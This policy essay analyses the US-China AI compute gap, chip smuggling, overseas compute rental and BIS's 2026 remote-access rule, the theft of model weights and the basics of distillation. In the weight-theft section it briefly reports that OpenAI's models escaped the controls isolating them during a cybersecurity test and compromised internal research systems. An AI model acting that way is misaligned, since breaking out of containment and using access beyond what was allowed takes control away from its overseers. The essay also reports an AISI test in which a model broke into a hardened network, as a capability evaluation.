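Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from about 5:1 to about 50:1. Epoch AI counted where chips have ended up since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, and found that the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, or roughly 7:1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used an earlier dataset of 500 large systems and found 75 percent of their compute in the United States and 15 percent in China, or 5:1.

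ChinaTalk counts compute by who uses it, so its figures include chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. It estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China in the spring of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for their known work and also got about 2.8 million, though he said this involved a good deal of guesswork.

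80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes the figure to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and describes it as an advantage in training compute. If that description is right, the figure doesn't compare all the chips in the two countries, and 7 to 1 is the better ratio for that.

The 50 to 1 figure, also from 80,000 Hours, compares how much AI compute the United States and China produce. If China makes about a fiftieth as much as the United States but has about a seventh as much, most of what it has came from abroad. The chip controls have been much better at limiting what China can make than what it can get.

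### What a leak is worth in time

One way to judge a leak is to ask how far it moves the adversary forward. Suppose that the compute used to train the best models grows fivefold each year. A rival that doubles its compute then gains

ln 2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years,

or about five months, because that is how long the frontier takes to double.

The same formula works for smuggling. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding the 660,000 smuggled ones multiplies this by 1.55, which gives

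12 × ln 1.55 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 3.3 months.

Epoch AI estimates that chip smuggling gives China an advantage of 1.6 to 6.3 months. Even the highest estimate, in which smuggled chips outnumber all the others in China, is about half a year.

These results are sensitive to the growth rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, and at that pace doubling a rival's compute is worth nine months rather than five. Heffernan's account of the Institute for Progress analysis gives a lower figure. A 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth about 13 months, which is a little over three months per doubling. The figure may be lower because developers also learn to get more out of the same chips each year, so a follower needs less compute than the leader did to reach the same level.

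The formula assumes that the rival's compute stays doubled, but the advantage from a single large shipment shrinks as the rival's other compute grows. If smuggled chips double a country's stock this year and its other compute then grows fivefold, the same chips add only a fifth next year, which is worth about six weeks of growth at that rate. Smugglers have to move more chips each year to preserve the advantage.

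The formula also treats all the smuggled chips as if one developer could use them together. Many are spread in small lots across dozens of sellers, which makes them useless for a big training run. But a small number can matter a lot if a capable developer gets them. The House committee cites reports that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation that the United States doesn't allow into China. The formula leaves out the quality of researchers and data, as well as distillation, which makes up roughly half of the 13 months in the Institute for Progress analysis.

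When serving a model, a company with half as many chips can answer roughly half as many requests, so each smuggled chip adds about as much capacity as the last one. But the number of smuggled chips is small by American standards. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI, more than twice the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by then. It used about half of them to serve its products.

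### The argument that chip controls are futile

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that none of this would hold China back for long. Their main evidence was Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent trained it on H20s, which it could then buy legally, and the model matched or beat leading open-weight models of the time, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, on several tests. Tencent made up for the weaker hardware with better software. The model used only some of its parts for each input and did much of its arithmetic with lower-precision numbers, and Tencent split it across many chips so that no single chip had to hold all of it. Gupta and colleagues also showed from Tencent's own papers that it had used restricted A100s and H100s for other models. They concluded that limits on chip performance become less effective as software improves.

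Gupta and colleagues were right that the H20 was a gap in the controls, and the US government tried to close it five months later. But American labs can use the same software. If a new technique doubles what every chip can do, a country with seven times as many chips still has seven times the capacity. Gupta and colleagues describe American university labs using such techniques because they are short of good chips. For software to erase the American lead, Chinese developers would have to keep finding improvements that American developers didn't copy.

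A reply to critics of the controls, published by the Asia Society in 2026, concedes that Chinese labs have built competitive models with a fraction of the American compute, but argues that this doesn't mean they can serve those models to the world. Its best example is Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, which had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of the previous daily number because its servers couldn't handle the demand. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of the shortage is due to export controls. Amazon also says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next.

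Gupta and colleagues' argument is much stronger when an adversary wants a fixed level of capability rather than parity with the best American models. Better software keeps reducing the number of chips needed to reach that level, and the leak has to be large enough only once. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents can support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time, so even the low estimate of 290,000 smuggled chips would be enough for several. If the chip controls were meant to keep China from training a model of that class, smuggling alone could supply enough chips to defeat them.

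## Renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The export licences restricted sales of the chips but left renting open as another way to obtain compute.

### Why the chip rules left renting open

US export rules cover goods, software and technical know-how that cross a border. A company that rents out computing time sends its customer none of these. The customer uploads data and a program, and the chips stay where they are. BIS therefore used to advise that the rules did not cover a provider of computing capacity, because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and calls it widely cited.

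In October 2023 BIS extended the chip rules to third countries. A supplier now needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, for example, if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. That covered a Chinese company's own data centre there, but it was much less clear whether it covered a Malaysian company's data centre with a Chinese tenant.

According to National Law Review (2026), demand for the chips fell sharply in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably moved some of those chips on to China, but National Law Review points out that there was little reason to smuggle when renting appeared to be legal.

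### What Chinese companies rent

In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips. 80,000 Hours, which recounts the trip, says they planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

That is a substantial amount of compute. If each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, the engineers had 2,400 of them. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If they got 40 percent of that speed in practice, a training run of GPT-4's class would take

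10²⁵ ÷ (2,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 10 million seconds,

or about four months, which is how long the Malaysian authorities would have had to end the rental before the engineers flew home with the finished weights.

Large companies rent too. 80,000 Hours says that Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore.

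80,000 Hours calls renting China's biggest channel for American compute but doesn't estimate its size. Subtracting one outside estimate from another gives a rough guess of 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for the spring of 2026 includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, while Epoch AI's figures imply that about 1.9 million were inside China at the end of 2025.

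This guess is uncertain, because China also acquired chips in the months between the two estimates, and because ChinaTalk's range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The rented amount could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 3 million. If it is 900,000, and compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, renting puts China about three months ahead of where it would otherwise be, which would make renting roughly as valuable as smuggling.

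### How the November rule works

BIS announced its rule on rented compute on 15 November 2026 and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.)

The rule controls renting by controlling the chips. For example, if a Norwegian company orders 5,000 H200s for a data centre, the seller needs a licence if it knows that the company will give Chinese customers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. If the company takes on those customers only after the chips arrive, it needs a licence itself, because BIS counts the change of use as a transfer within Norway even though the chips stay where they are. This requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including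 an operator who had no part in importing them. The same rules apply to customers from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

National Law Review calculates that 12,000,000 TPP is about 758 H200s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. This is less than half of what one customer could buy each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule. The engineers in Malaysia would have been well over the limit, since 95 servers with eight H200s or H100s each exceed it.

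BIS adds "linked" facilities together, so a data centre can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Facilities are linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

A chip seller must now obtain evidence of how the data centre it supplies screens customers, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country owns or controls them. The data centre must also check whom its customers are working for, because a Japanese firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company also counts towards the threshold. The preamble to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes this access as indirect.

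If the data centre can't or won't answer the seller's questions, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless he resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller who needs a licence only for uses he knows about would otherwise have a reason not to ask, but the presumption means he risks breaking the law if he ships to a customer who stays silent. He must also tell buyers that they will need a licence if they later serve restricted customers above the threshold, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

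BIS exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick the next video on a social network or suggest products in an online shop. It reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, so one that also generates text or images doesn't qualify. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS.

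ByteDance could presumably use this exemption to run TikTok's recommendations on rented chips, but the same chips can train a language model. BIS may find it hard to tell which one a distant data centre is doing.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers on a significant scale have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that operators must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS will decide each case individually.

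### The routes next to renting

The rule also covers two other ways in which a Chinese company could get around the ban on buying chips.

One way around the controls is to ship chips to a third country and smuggle them onward. The new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are meant to prevent this. They apply regardless of what the chips are for or how few Chinese customers the data centre has. Companies headquartered in America are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, but the exemption doesn't cover the data-centre rule. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without a licence, but needs one to rent more than 758 H200s there to a Chinese company.

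The other is to design a chip and have it made outside China by a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. BIS already presumed that an advanced processor from such a foundry was a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry could show otherwise. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule removes two ways of showing this for designers from China, several other groups of countries and the five newly restricted ones. These designers now generally have to be on an approved or authorised list. Otherwise, the foundry needs a licence for a restricted chip wherever it is going.

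This seems a sensible response to Huawei getting its dies from TSMC through another firm, but it also affects companies in some countries friendly to America. Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorised", so those without approved status face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Covering all three routes at once leaves Chinese buyers fewer alternatives, but a company that gets its rental past the new checks doesn't need a foundry.

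### What the rule leaves open

This rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. National Law Review explains that the rule does not cover chips in an American data centre because they have never been exported. A company that loses access to servers in Malaysia might therefore try to rent some in Virginia. American officials can investigate a data centre in Virginia more easily than one abroad, but they would need another law to cut off the customer.

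Renting below the threshold also remains open, but it isn't much use for training a frontier model. At the same 40 percent efficiency, 757 H200s would take about 13 months to complete a training run of GPT-4's class, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the AI Diffusion Rule's bar for advanced training. Spreading the run over several sites doesn't help, because coordinating it requires a network that would link the sites.

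Serving a model is easier to split across sites, since each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users. A company that wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in lots of 757 would still need more than 130 unlinked data centres, but a single lot is enough for an adversary that only wants to run a model for a few users.

These sums assume that the threshold applies to each customer separately. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H200s in the same building, none of them exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, but together they have more than six times that. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule doesn't clearly resolve whether to add such rentals together. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad still treated the question as open on 3 December in its guide to the rule's scope and limits, *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026). If BIS counts each customer separately, Chinese firms can rent far more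 in total without a licence.

AnJie Broad also explains that the rule covers only chips above BIS's performance limits. Chinese companies can still rent weaker ones in any quantity.

Concealed ownership is harder to measure. The rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a company can't avoid it by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. But a Chinese founder or minority shareholder doesn't automatically bring a company under the rule, and a front company can lie about who owns it. The same forged papers may fool both the seller and the data centre, even if both do their checks properly.

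A smuggler has to deceive the authorities only until the chips reach China, but someone who rents chips abroad under a hidden identity has to keep up the deception for as long as he needs them, and loses access as soon as the operator finds out. The government therefore has more chances to catch a renter, and catching him does more good.

BIS is also relying on other governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and a lower status in the export-control system. Such threats may work, since Malaysia introduced export permits for AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict the country's supply.

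Finally, BIS can approve rentals as well as sales. A company that can't rent H200s might get permission to buy them. The new rule probably matters more for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can't buy legally but could rent from data centres abroad.

### Whether BIS has the authority

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power to do all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, and the new rule appears to extend that power to a service: a foreign company renting out its own machines. BIS said in earlier guidance that the rules did not cover such a service.

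BIS also seemed to think it needed a new law. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through the cloud. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the bill had not become law when BIS published the rule. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A company that challenges the rule in court can ask why BIS wanted Congress to grant a power it now claims to have already.

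BIS's best answer is that it regulates the chips, not the service. That argument seems strong for new shipments, because BIS is setting a condition on exporting the chips from the United States or transferring them later. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns and isn't moving. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would be an exemption from.

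There is also a dispute over whether earlier rules covered some rentals. BIS now claims that its October 2023 rule did, because chips can be "for" a Chinese company that never takes delivery of them. In the passage Holland & Knight quote, BIS gives the example of a company that is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute)" remote user of a data centre. BIS says anyone who broke this requirement should report themselves.

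National Law Review ridicules the claim as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data centres "contestable". The wording of the 2023 rule leaves room for BIS's interpretation, since a seller who ships chips knowing that one Chinese company will use nearly all of them is arguably exporting them for that company. BIS's interpretation also fits with its older guidance, which was about the rental rather than the original shipment. But companies had little reason to expect this interpretation while BIS was telling them that computing capacity wasn't covered.

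The 50 percent test would leave a big gap on its own. In a data centre with 100,000 H200s, a Chinese company could rent 49,000 and stay below 50 percent, whereas the new threshold applies at 758. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia had told data-centre operators earlier in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Operators who followed that instruction could still be far over the new threshold two weeks later.

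### Objections from companies and from Beijing

Law firms that advise the industry complain mainly that the rule is hard to follow. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that operators will have to find a reliable way to measure access across all their customers, and may have to renegotiate contracts that don't entitle them to know what their customers do with the chips. Existing providers must get a licence within 90 days if they supply a "significant volume" of computing power, but BIS doesn't expressly define the phrase.

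Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that lenders could suffer too, because a data centre that loses its Chinese tenants has less money to repay its loans, and its equipment may be worth less as collateral. 80,000 Hours answers the commercial objection by arguing that American cloud companies are short of chips, so someone else will buy any that don't go to Chinese customers. That is more reassuring for Nvidia than for the owner of a half-empty data centre in Malaysia, because American customers may not want to move their work there.

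A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said the rule violated understandings between the two countries, according to VOA. He promised that China would take "necessary measures", which could mean retaliation in another area of trade.

Tang and Tran raise the objection that matters most for layered controls, which is that renters will switch to buying or smuggling hardware. Some surely will, but smugglers would have to more than double their 2025 volume to replace 900,000 rented chips within a year, and the licences for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries make smuggling harder. The rule can therefore reduce China's compute even if many renters find another source, though by less than the amount they used to rent.

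### Whether the route closed in time

BIS first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but existing data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until 17 February 2027. Renting will therefore have remained possible for more than four years after the government restricted sales. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule but said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

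The rule comes too late for any model that a Chinese company trained on rented chips during those years. Even the 90 days are valuable, because a cluster the size of the one in Malaysia can do about three-quarters of a GPT-4-class training run in that time.

The rule may still come early enough to affect later models. Frontier training keeps needing more compute, and having last year's weights doesn't give a company the capacity to train next year's model. An open rental route makes the chip licences much less effective, but they would regain much of their effect if the government closed the route.

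Whether the rental route closes depends on enforcement that has barely begun. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and could still move the threshold or grant licences generously. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described two directions American policy could take, either robust enforcement of the chip and compute controls or a transactional approach to China, and judged a middle path more likely than either. A lenient decision in February would let some of the largest rentals continue legally.

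## Theft of model weights and what a thief still needs

The engineers who flew to Malaysia needed months of rented computing time to train a model they could take home. A thief who copies a finished model from an American developer doesn't need to train one.

The claim that one open path defeats the other controls is most convincing here, because the stolen file replaces all the compute, data and know-how that went into it. The American research institute RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief with the file needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough compute to run the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the file itself, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token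 is a word or part of one).

The developer can't get stolen weights back or cut off the thief as it could a customer who breaks the rules. Its safeguards also stop protecting anyone. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on published weights "effectively meaningless" because whoever runs the model can remove them, and a thief can do the same with stolen weights.

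Most adversaries want to run the model as well as have it, though, and for that they still need chips.

### The hardware needed to run a stolen model

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold the weights in the memory of its AI chips. Suppose that a stolen model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers) and uses 8 bits, or one byte, for each. The file then fills 1,000 GB. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, and a standard server has eight of them:

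8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB.

One server is therefore enough for a few users. At $25,000 a chip, the price in two of the smuggling cases, its chips would cost $200,000. Developers keep the size of their best models secret. A larger model might need two or three servers, but anyone able to steal it would have little difficulty getting them.

The other 128 GB have to hold a running record of each conversation, which the model reads to generate each new token. Somala points out in *Ban the H20*, a ChinaTalk essay, that in long tasks this record can take up more memory than the weights. So a single server can handle many short questions at once, but only a few long documents.

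The thief can also make do with weaker chips. To write each token, the chips have to read through the weights again, so the speed of their memory often matters more than how fast they calculate. Nvidia's H20 has 96 GB of memory and can read 4,000 GB a second. Two servers with eight H20s each can hold the trillion-parameter model, and the time they need to read it once is

1,000 ÷ (16 × 4,000) ≈ 0.016 seconds.

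That allows about 60 tokens a second for a single user, before any losses from moving data between chips. That is faster than people read, and Chinese companies already own plenty of H20s.

With many users, the chips read the weights once for a whole batch of requests, and calculation starts to matter. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token. An H200 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and Somala says that chips typically achieve about 10 percent of their top speed when generating text. One server then produces

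8 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 800 tokens per second.

The table applies this rate to three uses of the stolen model. The numbers of users and agents are only examples. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, such as running an experiment.)

| Use | Tokens per second | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| A few users | up to 800 | 8 |
| 10 million people, each using 10,000 tokens a day | 1.16 million | 11,600 |
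| 100,000 research agents, each writing 50 tokens a second | 5 million | 50,000 |

These figures are rough. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which could cut the number of chips needed several-fold. But the number could also be higher, because people don't spread their questions evenly over the day and research agents need extra chips for their experiments.

### Where chip controls still help after a theft

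The first row includes some of the most worrying uses. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra try to break into a simulated company network, and the median run used 73.1 million tokens. A server writing 800 tokens a second would take about 25 hours to write that many. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have more than a trillion parameters, which would slow the server down, but the model probably read many of those tokens rather than writing them, and reading is faster. So a thief with one server could perhaps attempt an attack like this every day.

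Export controls can do little to keep a thief from getting a single server. Under the November rule, a Chinese customer can even rent up to 757 H200s in a foreign data centre without a licence. By the same arithmetic, those chips would serve about 650,000 people at 10,000 tokens each a day. But the thief would have to put the stolen weights on someone else's machines.

Whether a thief has enough chips for the larger uses depends on who the thief is. At the end of 2025, China had AI chips within its borders equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, and an H200 is roughly equivalent to one H100. Serving 10 million people would take less than 1 percent of that capacity, and running the 100,000 research agents would take less than 3 percent. Chip controls wouldn't prevent either use, although some other Chinese project would have to give up the chips. A heavily sanctioned country with few AI chips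 would find both uses much harder.

China couldn't run the stolen model at the scale American companies could with about seven times as many chips. Somala argues that this capacity increasingly determines how fast AI improves, because a country that can run more research agents can try more ideas.

Somala also gives a reason to doubt that the American advantage is so large. He says that DeepSeek's R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's comparable model, o1, and that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would more than make up for having a fifteenth of the hardware. But much of R1's efficiency came from its design. A Chinese lab that runs a stolen American model gets the American design and its running costs, and can reduce those costs only with techniques that work on any model.

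Chip controls therefore still protect against an adversary who wants to compete with the American AI industry, but they offer almost no protection against one who wants to hack a power company.

### How fast a stolen model ages

A stolen model keeps the abilities it had on the day of the theft while other models improve. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months. This fits the evaluation that found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older. A Chinese thief who steals an American model on the day of its release is therefore ahead of China's own labs for roughly six to nine months. If he steals it half a year later, he may gain very little, since he could soon download something as good.

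A thief gains most by stealing a model before its release, because the months the developer spends on testing add to the thief's lead. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, proposes that companies protect unreleased models well enough to stop at least the second most capable of RAND's five classes of attacker.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that AI's capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, a year after the theft the best models would be ahead of the stolen one by a factor of

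2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 in software and 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 in cybersecurity,

whatever exactly it means for a capability to double. AISI's test gives a more concrete idea. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed to break into the network every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra did the same for $168. Someone who had stolen Sol would have missed the capability altogether, while someone who had stolen GPT-6 Astra would merely be paying more for it.

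However, newer models aren't better at everything. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #197* that he thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is smarter than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and that he still does most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5.

The training costs that a thief avoids also shrink over time. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continues, an honest competitor could reproduce a model two years later with an eighth of the compute. GPT-4's training cost would drop from $78 million to about $10 million if cost fell in line with compute.

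If developers paused training, a stolen model would stay near the frontier for longer, so developers that pause have more reason to guard the weights they already have. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), Anthropic has put off training its next flagship model from November to January so that it can improve its security and oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models.

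For some purposes, a stolen model's age doesn't matter. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, it can still do so in five years. Age matters somewhat for hacking, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the security holes that the stolen one can exploit, but many organisations are slow to install the fixes.

### What a thief gains by further training

The thief can also try to keep up by training the model further. Removing its safeguards or adapting it to a particular task takes little compute, but keeping up with the frontier takes far more. Suppose again that the compute behind the best models grows fivefold a year. If the stolen model took one unit of compute to train, next year's will take five. Even if all the original training carried over, which is optimistic when the next model has a different design, the theft would save the thief a fifth of the compute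 for next year's model and about a twenty-fifth for the one after that.

A stolen model can help the thief in other ways. Somala describes how developers train a better model on a strong model's worked answers, and a thief can produce such answers without a developer limiting his requests. He can also have the model write code for his researchers. The weights reveal some of the techniques behind the model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but much of the know-how stays in the developer's code, documents and staff. A lab with good researchers and many chips would therefore gain the most from a theft. Chip controls limit how much such a lab can build on what it has stolen.

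### How hard the weights are to steal

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled a list of 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting software that nobody has updated. A thief might also find a second, less secure copy of the file, bribe an employee, or plug in a $180 USB cable that gives him remote control of a computer. The list extends to armed break-ins and military takeover. Many of the 38 are alternatives to one another, so a developer that defends well against one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to another. But a thief usually has to use several in sequence, and RAND counts an attack as successful even if it only brings him closer to the weights. Weight security is thus itself a small layered system, with both alternative routes and successive barriers.

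RAND sorts attackers into five classes and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which class a developer can keep out. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, summarises the classes in *Securing AI Model Weights* as ranging from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations. SL3 is meant to stop organised cybercrime and insiders, and only SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop the most capable attackers, including states. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. RAND's experts disagreed much more about what the stronger attackers can do than about the weaker ones, so nobody can be very sure that a developer has reached SL5.

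Model weights can be slow to steal because the files are so large. A server that writes 800 tokens a second sends out only about 3 kilobytes of text a second, so a developer can cap its outgoing traffic at 10 kilobytes a second. At that rate, copying 1,000 GB of weights would take about three years. But a popular model runs on many servers, and a thief who controlled 1,000 of them could copy a different thousandth of the file from each and finish in just over a day. Developers can also let staff and programs use a model without being able to read the weights file, which RAND considers practical because few jobs require reading it.

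### Where developers stand in 2026

Developers tend to announce their security measures rather than their level on RAND's scale. InfoCity reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 specialists to security, fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities and begun to introduce isolated computing clusters. The number fixed is hard to interpret without knowing how many vulnerabilities remain.

Outside security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three, though this comes only from a second-hand account, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, published on 4 December. The Financial Times, which first reported the reviews, called the companies' systems highly vulnerable to state hackers. That description follows almost directly from the rating, because level three isn't designed to stop state hackers.

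Even level three would take a company six to twelve months to reach, according to RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which proposes 262 security measures against 31 highly feasible attacks. By the time a company that starts today finishes, its current model will be worth much less to a Chinese thief, so the work mainly protects the next one.

Attackers also improve in the meantime. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network, starting without a password. AISI cautions against reading too much into the result, because it had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a misconfigured router let the model skip a step. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre adds that the test doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Still, the attack cost $168, so a thief could try it many times, and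 security that was adequate last year may no longer be enough.

In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI's systems. They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar accident, in which the company's own models escaped the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. Both cases suggest that a well-funded state could at least break in, though it would need to do more to reach the weights.

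An adversary who would be happy with any frontier model can also choose his victim. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the chances are independent, then the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

A developer with excellent security protects its own model, but adds little to the layer as a whole while a competitor's similar model is easier to steal.

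### What the lack of known thefts shows

Few thefts of model weights have come to light, according to an October 2026 Reuters report on letters that Congressman Ro Khanna had sent to AI developers. In 2024 RAND counted one leak of a leading model, or arguably two: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta's leak became known because the model appeared online, which a spy would avoid.

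How much the silence proves depends on how often a theft becomes public. Suppose that, before looking at the record, an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that somebody has secretly stolen a frontier model. If the public would hear about 80 percent of such thefts, the absence of any report should lower her estimate to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 percent.

If the public would hear about only 10 percent, her estimate falls to 47 percent, so she has learned almost nothing.

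For states, the lower figure is probably closer. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Criminals are more likely to give themselves away, because they can only make money by selling the weights or demanding a ransom. The lack of public reports is therefore decent evidence that criminals haven't stolen a frontier model, but weak evidence that governments haven't.

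Analysts can look for indirect signs instead. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that there was no way to determine whether DeepSeek had used stolen weights. It called theft unlikely because there were no secondary signs of it, but added that probably only the victim would notice. Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months, which is some evidence against theft by companies that release their models, since a lab with stolen frontier weights ought to be closer. But an intelligence agency would keep a stolen model to itself. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China privately has much better models than it shows.

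## Copying a model through its answers, and the limits of controls on data

A Chinese lab can learn from an American model without stealing its weights. In distillation, the lab opens an account, asks the model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that securing the weights does nothing to prevent distillation, because the lab copying the model collects its answers and never accesses the weights. Those answers are what the developer sells, so it could rule out distillation only by refusing to sell to anyone it didn't trust completely.

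### How distillation works

The lab starts with its own model (the student), which has already learned to predict text from a large part of the internet. It collects questions in an area where the student is weak, such as fixing faulty programs, and sends them to a stronger model (the teacher). It records the answers and, where it can get them, the steps of reasoning behind them. It throws out the bad answers, which is fairly easy with code because a computer can run it. Then it trains the student on the rest, adjusting the weights to make the student more likely to give the teacher's answer to each question.

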